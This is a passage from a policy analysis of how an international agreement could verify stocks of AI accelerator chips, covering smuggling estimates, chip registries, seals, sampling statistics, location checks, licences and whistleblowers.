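The answer changes over several years because errors in counting new chips add up. If nobody controlled acquisitions, that error might also be 5%, or 25,000 chips a year. Random errors would partly cancel out, but a cheating state would make the count too low every year. After five years, 125,000 chips could be missing from the count, which is more than the original error. Controlling acquisitions stops this number from growing, but verifiers need other methods to account for the chips already missing.

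Serial numbers also make chips easier to check than these statistics suggest, but only if someone has recorded the numbers. Nuclear accountants have to accept small unexplained losses because uranium powder sticks to pipes. Chips are separate objects, so if one isn't where the records place it, an inspector can ask about that particular chip, and measurement error can't explain its absence.

### The chips people already hold

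Epoch AI's smuggling study implies that the world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the stock has grown since. Koopmanschap and Barten use a similar figure of 20.2 million frontier chips. A 1% error in that count would be about 200,000 chips. If each is at least as fast as an H100, that is twice the 100,000 in the warehouse example, or enough for more than 12,000 clusters of 16 chips.

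The real gaps are wider than 1%. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown holders. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing which company owns a chip still doesn't reveal which building it is in.

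China's opening stock is particularly uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025 (a 90% interval), with a median of 660,000. Its analysts used two methods:

- They added up publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody noticed. This gave a median of 530,000.
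- They multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips that each might sell, which ranged from about 200 to 12,000 a year. This gave a median of 700,000.

The two methods roughly agree, which is mildly reassuring, but each depends on a guess. The first method's central guess is that investigators detect a quarter of smuggled chips, a rate that draws on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total would be much higher if they detect 10%, and much lower if they detect 80%. Scher and colleagues earlier estimated that 100,000 to 1 million H100s had been smuggled, a range that overlaps with Epoch AI's.

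By Epoch AI's figures, the chips in alleged smuggling cases equal about a quarter of the computing power that China imported legally or produced itself, so those two sources supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the smuggled chips gives a total between 1.5 and 2.8 million, or about 30% either side of the midpoint. The 5% error in the worked example therefore looks optimistic for an outsider's estimate.

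The main proposed remedy is for each state to declare its clusters when it joins. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives a state 120 days to locate its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and submit a register with their locations and serial numbers, which it must then update every 90 days. In the appendix, however, they expect the smallest clusters to take longer to find. Authorities would be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would have two years to track down the rest.

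Verifiers would check the register against several years of sales records from chip companies and server builders. Scher and colleagues argue that even secret government programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some stage. Front companies weaken this check, but NVIDIA would still have a record of the original sale.

People who hold smuggled chips have reason not to register them. An amnesty could help, by promising that owners who declare their chips before a deadline won't face penalties for how they got them. Both Washington and the country where the chips are would have to make that promise. American export law applies to foreign resellers too, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, whereas selling these chips inside China isn't illegal.

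Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments could buy the chips, or let owners keep them in a monitored facility with subsidised electricity. At the draft's 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, buying 660,000 would cost about $20 billion. At the late-2026 asking prices in mainland China, where an eight-chip H200 server costs about $900,000, it would be closer to $74 billion. Large governments could afford either sum, but they would be paying smugglers well, and an offer announced too early would encourage people to buy more chips before the deadline.

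Neither money nor an amnesty would tempt a government that wants a secret reserve. The best precedent for that case is South Africa, which joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 after secretly building six nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors used years of operating records from its enrichment plants to work out how much bomb-grade uranium it should have, and found no sign that its declaration was incomplete. But South Africa had chosen to disarm and wanted the inspectors to believe it. A government with something to hide could alter its records or claim to have lost them.

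Recording a sale when it happens is much easier than reconstructing it years later. Epoch AI did not trace about 22% of the chips in its count to particular owners, though smaller known companies hold some of them. If that share stays the same, verifiers will have to trace about 220,000 more chips for every million sold before recording begins. Governments can start recording sales before there is a treaty, and Scher and colleagues include chip tracking among the steps governments could take now.

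### When a state makes its own chips

The case for acquisition records depends on the seller not wanting to help the buyer cheat. This condition fails if a state makes its own chips, because the factory, the customer and the regulator may all answer to the same government.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's emerging domestic supply chain makes some notable AI chips. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC produces accelerators for Huawei without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced equipment for printing circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Monitoring sales of EUV machines would therefore miss these chips. Chinese accelerators can also contain foreign-made dies. In 2024, dies that TSMC had made for another customer were found in Huawei accelerators, so inspectors at a foreign factory would need to check its customers as well as its output.

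If outsiders could estimate a state's production of 500,000 chips a year only to within 20%, the state could hide 100,000 chips a year without contradicting the estimate. After five years, it would have hidden 500,000 chips, equal to a full year's production.

The usual answer is to put monitors at the factory. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by letting American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of certain missile plants for thirteen years. They could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile.

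Chips are far easier to carry out. An H100 die weighs about 1.5 grams, so 10,000 weigh 15 kilograms and would fit in a rucksack. Monitors would have to search people as well as lorries, and would probably learn more from wafer counts and cameras than from a weighbridge. The memory makers' records would also help, as long as the hidden dies needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. If Chinese companies can make enough HBM themselves, China's government would control that evidence too.

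A state might instead build a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think a plant that makes frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build covertly today, and they expect this to hold for some years. Baker would look for secret factories by monitoring sales of chip-making machines and materials, and by searching satellite images for construction. The opening stock problem also applies to machines that a state already owns, but it is much smaller than for chips, because a modern lithography machine weighs many tonnes and depends on regular servicing and spare parts.

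If monitors can't track production somewhere, the fallback in the draft by Scher and colleagues is to halt it there. This works in a member state that lets inspectors confirm that a plant has stopped. Members could only refuse to sell chips and equipment to a state outside the agreement, and estimate how many chips it gets anyway.

Even access to TSMC requires some diplomacy. Many of its most important plants are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so Taiwan and China could hardly sign an ordinary treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

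### Gaming and workstation cards

Graphics cards for gaming and design work can also train AI models, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis. Shavit excludes personal computers from monitoring because policing how people use them would be ethically unacceptable. He accepts that unmonitored chips, together with accelerators already sold, set a minimum size for the training runs his system can reliably detect.

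Scher and colleagues base their threshold on the total computing power or memory in one place, regardless of what the chips were designed for. By their measure of processing performance, NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card has about a third of the power of an H100, so 48 of them in one building would exceed the limit. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory, would reach the memory limit first, with 14 cards.

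Enforcing this at the point of sale would be difficult. Companies sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, mostly to people with no interest in training AI. The draft asks states only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent and to notice when someone is assembling a cluster. If that limit applies to whole orders, an order of three RTX 4090s would exceed it. A higher limit for bulk orders would be more practical, but a buyer could get around it by placing many small orders.

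Graphics cards are a poor substitute for accelerators. Matching the peak speed of 100,000 H100s would take about 300,000 RTX 4090s. The cards alone would draw up to 135 megawatts, compared with 70 megawatts for the H100 modules. Each card has less than a third of an H100's memory, and the cards exchange data much more slowly, so a large training run would fall well short of their peak speed. A state would have little reason to use them unless effective controls kept it from getting accelerators.

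Better algorithms would make it easier to substitute consumer cards for AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect training methods that need less communication between chips to make consumer cards more useful. Algorithmic progress is also one reason Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research as well as chips. If the computing needed for a given capability kept halving every eight months, a training run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 1,600 in four years, or 4,700 gaming cards if they worked at their peak speed. Sellers would be unlikely to notice an order of that size if several buyers split it.

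## Keeping account of chips after they are bought

A sales record starts to go out of date as soon as the first buyer moves or resells the chip. A case in Shanghai illustrates this. In November 2026, Bloomberg's reporters examined loan documents in which a Chinese firm had offered an NVIDIA GB300 rack as collateral. Shipping such a rack to China requires an American licence. The reporters entered the serial number from the documents into a public warranty database, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The database identified the maker as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company. Gigabyte then traced serial numbers from the site to shipments it had sent to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*. The company said it didn't know how the machines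 had got from there to Shanghai.

Tracking stopped at the first buyer. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, described the same gap to a Senate committee in December 2026. He conceded that people had smuggled computers with NVIDIA chips into China, and traced the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

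A custody record, which documents who has held an identified chip, where and when, would cover these later steps. A switched-off chip is in one way easier to track than a running one, because it may sit on the same shelf for years. But it can't respond to an electronic check, so somebody has to go and look at it.

### A registry of individual chips

Baker's scheme begins with the machines that make chips and also covers the chips after they leave the factory. Every advanced AI chip would have a unique identifier, and states would keep an international organisation informed of its location. Owners could keep data-centre-quality chips only in production facilities, data centres, storage facilities and plants that destroy old chips, apart from a limited time in transit between them.

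Under this rule, an owner could still store boxed accelerators, but only at a declared address. If inspectors found a crate of H100s anywhere else, its location alone would violate the rule.

The registry's entry for a boxed server might list the serial numbers of the server and its eight accelerators, the owner, the warehouse and shelf, the arrival date, the sender and the seal number. Companies that store parts carefully already record much of this. Part 3 of IEC 62435, the series of standards on storing semiconductors, covers the data that should accompany stored parts so that people can still trace them years later. The standard is meant to help owners know what is in the box, and an agreement would add a duty to send the data to somebody else.

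Sender and receiver would both report each transfer. If one company reports sending 800 accelerators and the other reports receiving 792, the registry's staff can ask about the eight missing serial numbers. This doesn't help if both companies are lying or the receiver is a front. Transit also needs a time limit, because without one a smuggler could report chips as "on the way" indefinitely.

A warehouse operator who can't produce a chip might also claim to have shipped it out yesterday. Baker would prevent this by requiring operators to hold each chip for a minimum period before sending it on. The IAEA uses a similar method called "mailbox declarations", in which a plant's operator logs items in advance, in a form that can't be altered later, and keeps them on site long enough for a surprise visit. If chips had to stay for at least 30 days and inspectors came at least every 30 days, every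 consignment would be present for at least one visit.

Governments may not want to reveal where their chips are, though Baker points out that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Thieves could also use a leaked chip registry to find warehouses worth billions of dollars. Owners could instead submit a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry, a short code that commits them to the entry without revealing it, and disclose only the entries that inspectors pick. Inspectors would still learn the address of any building they visited.

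### Seals and cameras

Checking a boxed chip means opening the crate, which is slow, and the result is reliable only until somebody can get at the crate again. A tamper-evident seal makes the result last longer. A typical seal is a loop of wire or optical fibre that passes through the crate's fastenings and ends in a numbered body with a random pattern, such as scratches in metal. The inspector photographs the pattern when fitting the seal and checks it against the photograph on the next visit. Someone can still open the crate, but it's hard to do so without leaving a broken loop or a pattern that doesn't match.

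Inspectors have a lot of practice with seals. The IAEA verified about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, according to figures Baker cites.

Opening every crate in the earlier example of 12,500 boxed servers would take about 3,100 hours, at 15 minutes per crate. Checking every seal would take about 420 hours, at two minutes per seal, or roughly two weeks' work for five people. Seals could therefore make it practical to check the whole stock, which would catch even a small diversion.

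Someone has to verify the contents before fitting the first seal, because the seal can't reveal that the original declaration was false. The crate also has to be hard to open any other way. An owner who can unscrew the back panel can remove the chips without touching the seal on the front, so the seal's loop should go around the whole crate, or the inspectors should seal the server's own case as well.

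Cameras can make up for some of these weaknesses. Baker proposes using them in storage facilities and throughout transit. A warehouse of boxed chips is easy to watch because on most days nothing should move, and software can pick out the few minutes when something does. Inspectors would need cameras that the owner can't feed with old footage. If a camera failed for a night, inspectors would go back to checking seals and opening a sample of crates.

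Seals complicate maintenance, because the owner needs to open the stock to replace desiccant, recharge batteries and test power supplies. The owner could schedule this work for inspectors' visits, or store the batteries and power supplies separately, outside the seals. Separate storage also helps the verifier, because nobody can start a server quickly if its power supplies are in another town.

Inspectors also have to check that a declared warehouse holds nothing extra and isn't a disguised data centre. Baker suggests they compare the building with its declared plans, look for hidden rooms and watch what leaves during a visit. The power supply is another simple check, because a building with a 100-kilowatt supply can't run 12,500 servers that need 128 megawatts. An agreement could therefore require owners to store chips in buildings with small power supplies.

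### Broken chips

An owner might try to remove chips from the registry by falsely reporting that they have failed. If 1% of chips failed each year, a stock of 100,000 accelerators would produce about a thousand dead chips annually, so a thousand false reports would look normal. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore counts broken chips as working until somebody certifies their destruction, which means the owner has to keep the dead modules and be able to show them. The rule also makes technical sense, because a technician may be able to repair a module or take parts from it.

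Inspectors watching the destruction would need to read the identifier first, then see that the accelerator's processor, not just its circuit board, goes into the shredder or furnace.

Baker mentions a compulsory storage period before destruction as a cheaper alternative to monitoring, long enough for the chips to become unusable or obsolete. That looks weak for accelerators that can stay usable for ten years or more, since a three-year wait would only add to the dormant stock.

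### How many chips to check

When there are no seals, or when inspectors don't trust them, they can check a random sample. They choose identifiers from the registry, the owner produces those chips, and the inspectors confirm that each one is there. The chance of finding at least one gap is

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

where m is the share of declared chips that are missing and n is the number that inspectors check. This is the calculation from the earlier example of emptied crates, written for any share. If 1% of 100,000 declared chips are missing, checking 300 finds a gap about 95% of the time.

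The total number of chips doesn't appear in the formula, and it matters much less than the share that is missing. If 1% are missing, 300 checks work about as well for ten million chips as for 100,000.

| Missing from 100,000 | Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 16 | 0.016% | about 18,700 |

The last row shows the largest group of chips that the draft by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. For that row, the formula slightly overstates how many chips inspectors would need to check, because it allows for checking the same chip twice, which they wouldn't do. The exact figure is about 17,000, still more than a sixth of the stock.

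Repeated visits help detect smaller diversions. If 100 chips are missing, one visit with 300 checks has a 26% chance of finding a gap, but ten such visits have a 95% chance, as long as the chips stay missing and each visit checks a new sample. With a visit every quarter, that takes about two and a half years. Inspectors of a dormant stock can wait that long if the concern is gradual diversion, but not if the owner could be training a model within a month.

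The number of crates inspectors need to open also depends on how the owner removes chips. If the owner takes out 125 whole servers, as in the earlier example, inspectors need to open about 300 crates. If the owner instead takes one accelerator from each of 1,000 servers, 8% of the crates are affected, and opening 36 crates and checking everything inside would be enough.

Baker used a version of this formula to estimate that even if there were 2.5 billion AI chips worldwide, inspectors would need 58,000 checks a year for a 90% chance of noticing that 100,000 were missing, or 580,000 checks if 10,000 were missing. For the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, inspectors would need about 4,700 checks to have the same chance of noticing 10,000 missing. That is fewer than a fifth of the seals the IAEA verifies in a year, although with a truly random sample the inspectors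 would have to travel to many more buildings than this number suggests.

These figures cover only declared chips. Suppose a state declares 100,000 accelerators and keeps another 100,000 in an undeclared warehouse. Every declared chip is in its place, so m is zero and so is the detection probability, even if inspectors check all 100,000 declared chips. Evidence of the second warehouse has to come from another source, such as a seller's list containing undeclared serial numbers.

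Baker reckons that the complete system has at least five layers of defence against anyone who tries to hold and use many AI chips at undeclared sites, but this is too generous for boxed chips. Satellite images and monitoring of data-centre equipment purchases, two of the methods for finding undeclared sites, wouldn't reveal chips stored in a warehouse. Challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites, and human informants remain useful, but inspectors need a lead before they can demand a visit.

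### Real labels on empty servers

The sampling formula works only if inspectors can recognise the chip they asked to see. *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes an indictment, unsealed in March 2026, in which the accused allegedly kept thousands of empty dummy servers to show to inspectors. Workers had allegedly moved the serial number labels from the real machines to the dummies. Supermicro is not a defendant and said the alleged conduct broke its policies.

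These are allegations, but they are directly relevant to dormant stocks. The dummies were allegedly presented as servers waiting for local customers to install them. Inspectors would expect such servers to be switched off, so they would not have found it odd that the dummies were silent and cold. An empty shell would have been much harder to explain in a working data centre.

If an inspector reads only the label, a dummy with a genuine label passes every time. The formula can allow for this by multiplying m by d, the chance that a check exposes a fake:

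detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − m × d)ⁿ

If 1% of the servers have been replaced by dummies and inspectors check 300 servers, the probability of finding at least one dummy is 95%, provided that checking a dummy always exposes it. The probability falls to 26% if checking a dummy exposes it only one time in ten, and to zero, however many servers are checked, if inspectors look only at the label.

If nearly all the servers in a warehouse are empty, opening one or two is enough to expose fakes as crude as the alleged ones. The case is therefore a stronger argument for opening servers than for checking more serial numbers. However, a state could prepare much better fakes, such as real servers with older or broken accelerators under the right labels.

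The most reliable identity check uses a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. The inspector sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against a record from the manufacturer. A fake carrying a real chip's label would fail because it lacks the key. Inspectors have to switch a chip on to test it, but they don't have to test the whole sample. They could look inside 300 servers and start 30 of them. If a tenth of the stock were convincing fakes, those 30 tests would have about a 96% chance of exposing at least one.

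The list of identifiers should come from the manufacturer, since a dishonest owner could supply a list that matches the fakes. Cameras can help too. Tom's Hardware described surveillance pictures of workers transferring the labels.

An owner can also refuse an inspection. The Korea Times reported that Huang told the Senate that NVIDIA's general counsel had put Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud provider with about 50,000 chips that NVIDIA couldn't find at its sites, on a no-sale list after some inspections were blocked. He also said that NVIDIA had found no proof of smuggling by the company. On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Both measures limit future purchases but give nobody a right to see the chips that Megaspeed already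 had, so an agreement would need to make refusing an inspection a violation.

### Asking a running chip where it is

Location verification lets outsiders check where a running chip is without visiting it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual proposal, which relies on trusted "landmark" servers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a message, the chip replies with its signed identity, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. That time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark, because the signal has to travel there and back within it.

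Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. Suppose a chip is meant to be near a landmark in Kuala Lumpur and responds to it in 10 milliseconds. The chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the landmark by fibre, or 1,500 if someone has arranged a radio link at the full speed of light. Both limits rule out Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away.

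Forwarding the message to a distant chip doesn't help a smuggler, because it only adds delay. To fake a quick answer, the smuggler would have to extract the secret key from the chip and put it in a machine near the landmark. A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one, since busy networks and indirect cables also cause delay.

Location verification can't tell apart places that are close together. Hong Kong and Shenzhen are next to each other, and 30 kilometres of fibre adds only 0.3 milliseconds to a signal's round trip, too little to distinguish from ordinary network delays. The method could not have shown whether an H200 had crossed the border between them.

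NVIDIA already has software of this kind. In late November 2026 it announced that non-American "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool verifies the identity and location of chips for Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. It relies on server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

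Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre accelerators, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count. NVIDIA also plans physical inspections after delivery, which would be more useful for boxed chips. However, TechRadar noted that NVIDIA hadn't disclosed penalties for customers who don't comply.

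### The Chip Security Act

American legislators want to make checks like these compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version 42 to 0 in March 2026.

Accounts differ on what the committee approved. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, the bill doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off. It lets them comply through existing security practices, and gives the Commerce Department a year to write rules on reporting unauthorised movements and changes of user. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* summarises a congressional committee's press release, which describes the bill as requiring location verification.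 Both accounts could be right if companies can meet the requirement with software or procedures they already have.

On 3 December 2026, Congress was still considering the bill along with other chip bills. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto. The Senate's version of the defence bill included it by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), but Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that revised wording was still circulating. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group that favours AI safety legislation, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip bills would pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

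A duty to report unauthorised movements would be more useful for boxed chips than a location check, because a warehouse manager can report a missing crate even if the chips inside have never been switched on.

### What silence could mean

A boxed accelerator has no power, so it can't reply to a landmark. The verifier sees the same silence from chips in four very different situations:

| Why the chip is silent | What an honest owner can show | How an inspector could confirm it |
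|---|---|---|
| Stored | An address and a seal number | Check the seal, or open the crate |
| Broken | The dead module | Read its identifier and try to start it |
| Disconnected | A running machine cut off from the internet | Test its identity on site |
| Diverted | Nothing, unless the owner has prepared a substitute | The owner fails to produce the real chip |

Chips are often disconnected for legitimate reasons. Armed forces, banks and some laboratories keep sensitive computers off the internet, and they would object to opening a connection just to prove where their chips are. When a chip doesn't respond, location verification can't show whether it is legitimately offline or has been diverted, so the verifier needs some other way to handle these cases.

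The simplest response is to treat a loss of contact with a chip as a reason to inspect it. Owners would tell the registry before they box or disconnect a chip. If a chip stopped reporting without notice, the owner would have a few days to explain why and then to produce the chip.

Location verification would help inspectors look for a stored stock only by reducing the number of other chips they have to visit, but that could save them a great deal of work. Suppose a registry covers a million chips, of which 950,000 answer from the right place, 49,000 are silent for honest reasons, and 1,000 are silent because they have gone missing. If inspectors sampled randomly from the whole registry, they would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If they sampled only the 50,000 silent chips, 2% of which are missing, they would need about 150.

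Inspectors would have to accept that 98% of the silent chips in this example have an innocent explanation. They would also have to move quickly, because most of their warning time would be the time it takes to install the chips.

Many chips already sold could join such a system, because a software update may be enough if the chip is running and its hardware can prove its identity. Transformer mentions a successful demonstration with H100s. But the owner has to enrol the chip. An accelerator that went straight from a smuggler into a warehouse has never sent a signal, so the absence of one won't trigger an alarm.

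### Trackers with their own batteries

A tracker with its own battery can report from a crate in which nothing else is running, and the battery could last for years. Suppose a tracker has one AA-sized lithium cell of 2.4 amp-hours, draws 10 microamps in standby, and uses 100 milliamps for a minute whenever it reports its position. The cell would last about three and a half years with daily reports and nearly fourteen with weekly ones. Cold, age and repeated attempts to find a signal would shorten its life.

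Reception is harder because satellite navigation signals are weak and mostly don't get through a metal roof, let alone a metal server case. A tracker on the outside of the crate is more likely to get a signal, but it's also easier to remove.

The larger weakness is that a tracker reports only its own position. An owner can take the chips out of the crate and leave the tracker on the shelf, where it will go on sending the right address for years. To guard against this, a designer could combine the tracker with a seal, so that it sends an alarm when someone opens the crate. Inspectors would then learn of a break-in within a day or a week, when otherwise they might not learn of it until the next visit. Such an alarm seems worth paying for in a large declared store, though a state may refuse to allow foreign transmitters in a military depot.

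Trackers suit shipments better than long storage, because a journey lasts days and the route is known in advance. Baker includes satellite positioning devices for vehicles in transit, along with cameras.

Inspectors can fit a tracker to a crate of old chips as easily as to a crate of new ones, because the tracker doesn't require any special features in the chips. They can do this only if the owner lets them in, so the method works for declared stocks of old chips but not for hidden ones.

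### Licences that expire

The most ambitious response is to build chips that run at full speed only with a valid licence, a short file that the licensing body has signed for that particular chip. When the licence ran out, the owner would have to apply for another and might have to show where the chip was. A thief or treaty violator could still take 100,000 accelerators out of storage and install them, but they would be useless without valid licences.

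A licence's expiry date is hard to enforce on a stored chip. The chip has no power to keep a clock running, and an owner could set a server's battery-powered clock back to any date. The chip could instead count the hours it has run and record them in permanent memory. But the count would stop while the chip was in storage, so an unused 30-day licence would still have all 30 days left ten years later.

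At 10¹⁵ useful operations per second for each chip, 100,000 H100s with 30 unused days on their licences could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, or 260 times the largest training run in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Licences would have to last less than three hours to keep the unused allowance below one such run.

A better design would cancel the licence whenever the power goes off. Each time it starts, the chip would generate a new random number and accept only a licence that includes it. A licence issued before storage would be useless, even if it had not expired. But every restart would need a new licence, which would be a nuisance for a large data centre and dangerous if the licensing service broke down. Operators of disconnected machines would have to carry the numbers and licences back and forth by hand.

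The body that issues licences could also switch off a country's computing by refusing to renew them. China would be unlikely to accept chips that depend on an American office, and the United States would object to depending on a Chinese one. The chips could require signatures from both governments, but then either could stop the other's data centres in a dispute. The House bill proposes much less than this, according to ZDNet Korea.

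Storage also gives an attacker time. A state with thousands of identical chips could take many of them apart in search of a way round the licence, and one flaw might let it unlock every chip of that model. Makers can fix flaws in running chips with software updates, but stored chips don't receive them, so they would still have a flaw that researchers published three years after the chips were boxed.

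Even so, licences could disable an undeclared stock that nobody has found, provided the manufacturer built the feature in and the owner couldn't defeat it. Seals, trackers and location checks can't do this, so licences would be the strongest of the three responses for future chips if governments could agree on who holds the keys.

Licences built into new chips do little about those already sold. An update might add a form of licence to existing chips, but an owner planning a violation wouldn't install it, and it would be easier to remove without protected hardware. Unlicensed chips might also become more valuable to people who want to avoid the controls. If manufacturers began building licences into chips in 2027, inspectors would still need to track crates of older ones until at least the late 2030s.

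## Evidence beyond the records: people, intelligence and switching on

Seals, samples and location checks all start from a list of chips that somebody has sold or declared. Verifiers could still learn about a stock that is missing from every list, either from someone who knows about it or by noticing when the owner installs the chips. If either happened often enough, the argument's third premise, that knowledge of stored chips must come mainly from records, would be wrong.

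### What tips did for nuclear inspectors

Baker identifies four states where the IAEA investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA began investigating mainly or entirely because national intelligence agencies had tipped it off. In Iraq, inspectors were using exceptional powers that the UN Security Council granted after the 1991 Gulf War. Baker found no state where the IAEA's ordinary procedures had first led it to a secret facility.

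Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities without the IAEA noticing, and Iraq ran its secret programme in buildings next to declared ones.

But three states out of four isn't a success rate for intelligence agencies, because the count leaves out secret sites that nobody found. The IAEA also received the tip about Syria's reactor only after Israel had bombed it. According to Baker, the negotiators who designed the original safeguards tended to assume that national agencies would find secret facilities and report them, which didn't happen with Iraq. Agencies can also report weapons that don't exist. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely over suspected hidden weapons stocks, which inspectors never found.

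Agencies also had more to look for in the nuclear cases. A reactor takes years to build and needs unusual equipment, whereas boxed chips need only a warehouse. An agency would depend on informers, intercepted messages and trade data to find them.

Trade data may be the most promising of these. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests searching customs records for unexplained surges in chip imports and having banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. Buying 100,000 accelerators for about $2.7 billion would involve banks, insurers and carriers. Shell companies could hide some of this, and a state that made its own chips would avoid customs. When the method works, it detects the purchase, so it supports the argument's emphasis on acquisition even though the information comes from intelligence agencies.

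Records also make tips easier to check. When the IAEA asked Syria about its large purchases of the mineral barite, Syria said they were for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. An owner asked about a suspicious warehouse would likewise have to invent a story that matched the seller's and carrier's papers.

Scher and colleagues would leave most intelligence work to the member states, since giving an international body its own spy service would be unprecedented. They acknowledge that states may be unable to gather intelligence inside a rival's military facilities, where a government would probably hide its chips. Intelligence agencies also choose what to share with inspectors, and may withhold information to protect a source.

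### How many people would know

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list the people who might know about a secret AI data centre, including officials, AI researchers, builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers, and people in finance and purchasing. The number of researchers alone can be large. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini.

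Storing AI chips takes far fewer people than using them. The figures below are rough guesses for 100,000 H100s, though the contributor lists give some basis for the number of researchers.

| Who might know | Secret data centre | Stored stock |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and managers | 10 to 30 | 5 to 20 |
| Purchasing, finance and legal staff | 20 to 50 | 5 to 20 |
| Builders and equipment suppliers | 500 to 2,000 | None, if the warehouse already exists |
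| Technicians, guards and warehouse staff | 100 to 200 | 10 to 40 |
| AI researchers and engineers | 100 to 500 | None until the owner uses the chips |
| Total | About 700 to 2,800 | 20 to 80 |

If each person has the same small chance q of revealing the secret in a year, the chance that at least one of n people does so within t years is

chance of a leak ≈ 1 − (1 − q)^(n × t)

Nobody knows q, the chance that any one person who knows about a site will leak the secret in a given year. If q were 0.2%, the chance of a leak within a year would be 86% for a data centre known to 1,000 people and about 10% for a warehouse known to 50. But boxed chips can be stored for a long time, and over ten years the warehouse's chance would rise to 63%. If q were only 0.02%, the warehouse's ten-year chance would be about 10%.

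The formula treats people as independent, but they aren't, because a government can vet all its staff, watch them and threaten their families. Many would also know too little to report anything. A forklift driver may believe that the crates hold office servers, and even a guard who knows they hold accelerators may not know that the state left them off its declaration. If only ten people understood the whole secret, and each had a 0.2% chance of leaking it per year, the chance of a leak within ten years would fall from 63% to 18%.

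Wasil and colleagues list secrecy and a small organisation as the obvious ways to evade whistleblowers. Storing chips makes both easier. Baker and colleagues point out that automation could also shrink the staff of a secret data centre, although they expect that people would still have to build and maintain it.

### Getting people to talk

Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include whistleblower protections, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists such protections among four ways to check on AI developers. Whistleblowing needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that human intelligence, including spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews, could be ready in less than a year.

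*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines why people report wrongdoing, using 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. At least 90% were insiders, and at least 87% seemed to have a moral motive. Money was part of the motive in 27% of cases, even though rewards were rarely available. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four people received death threats.

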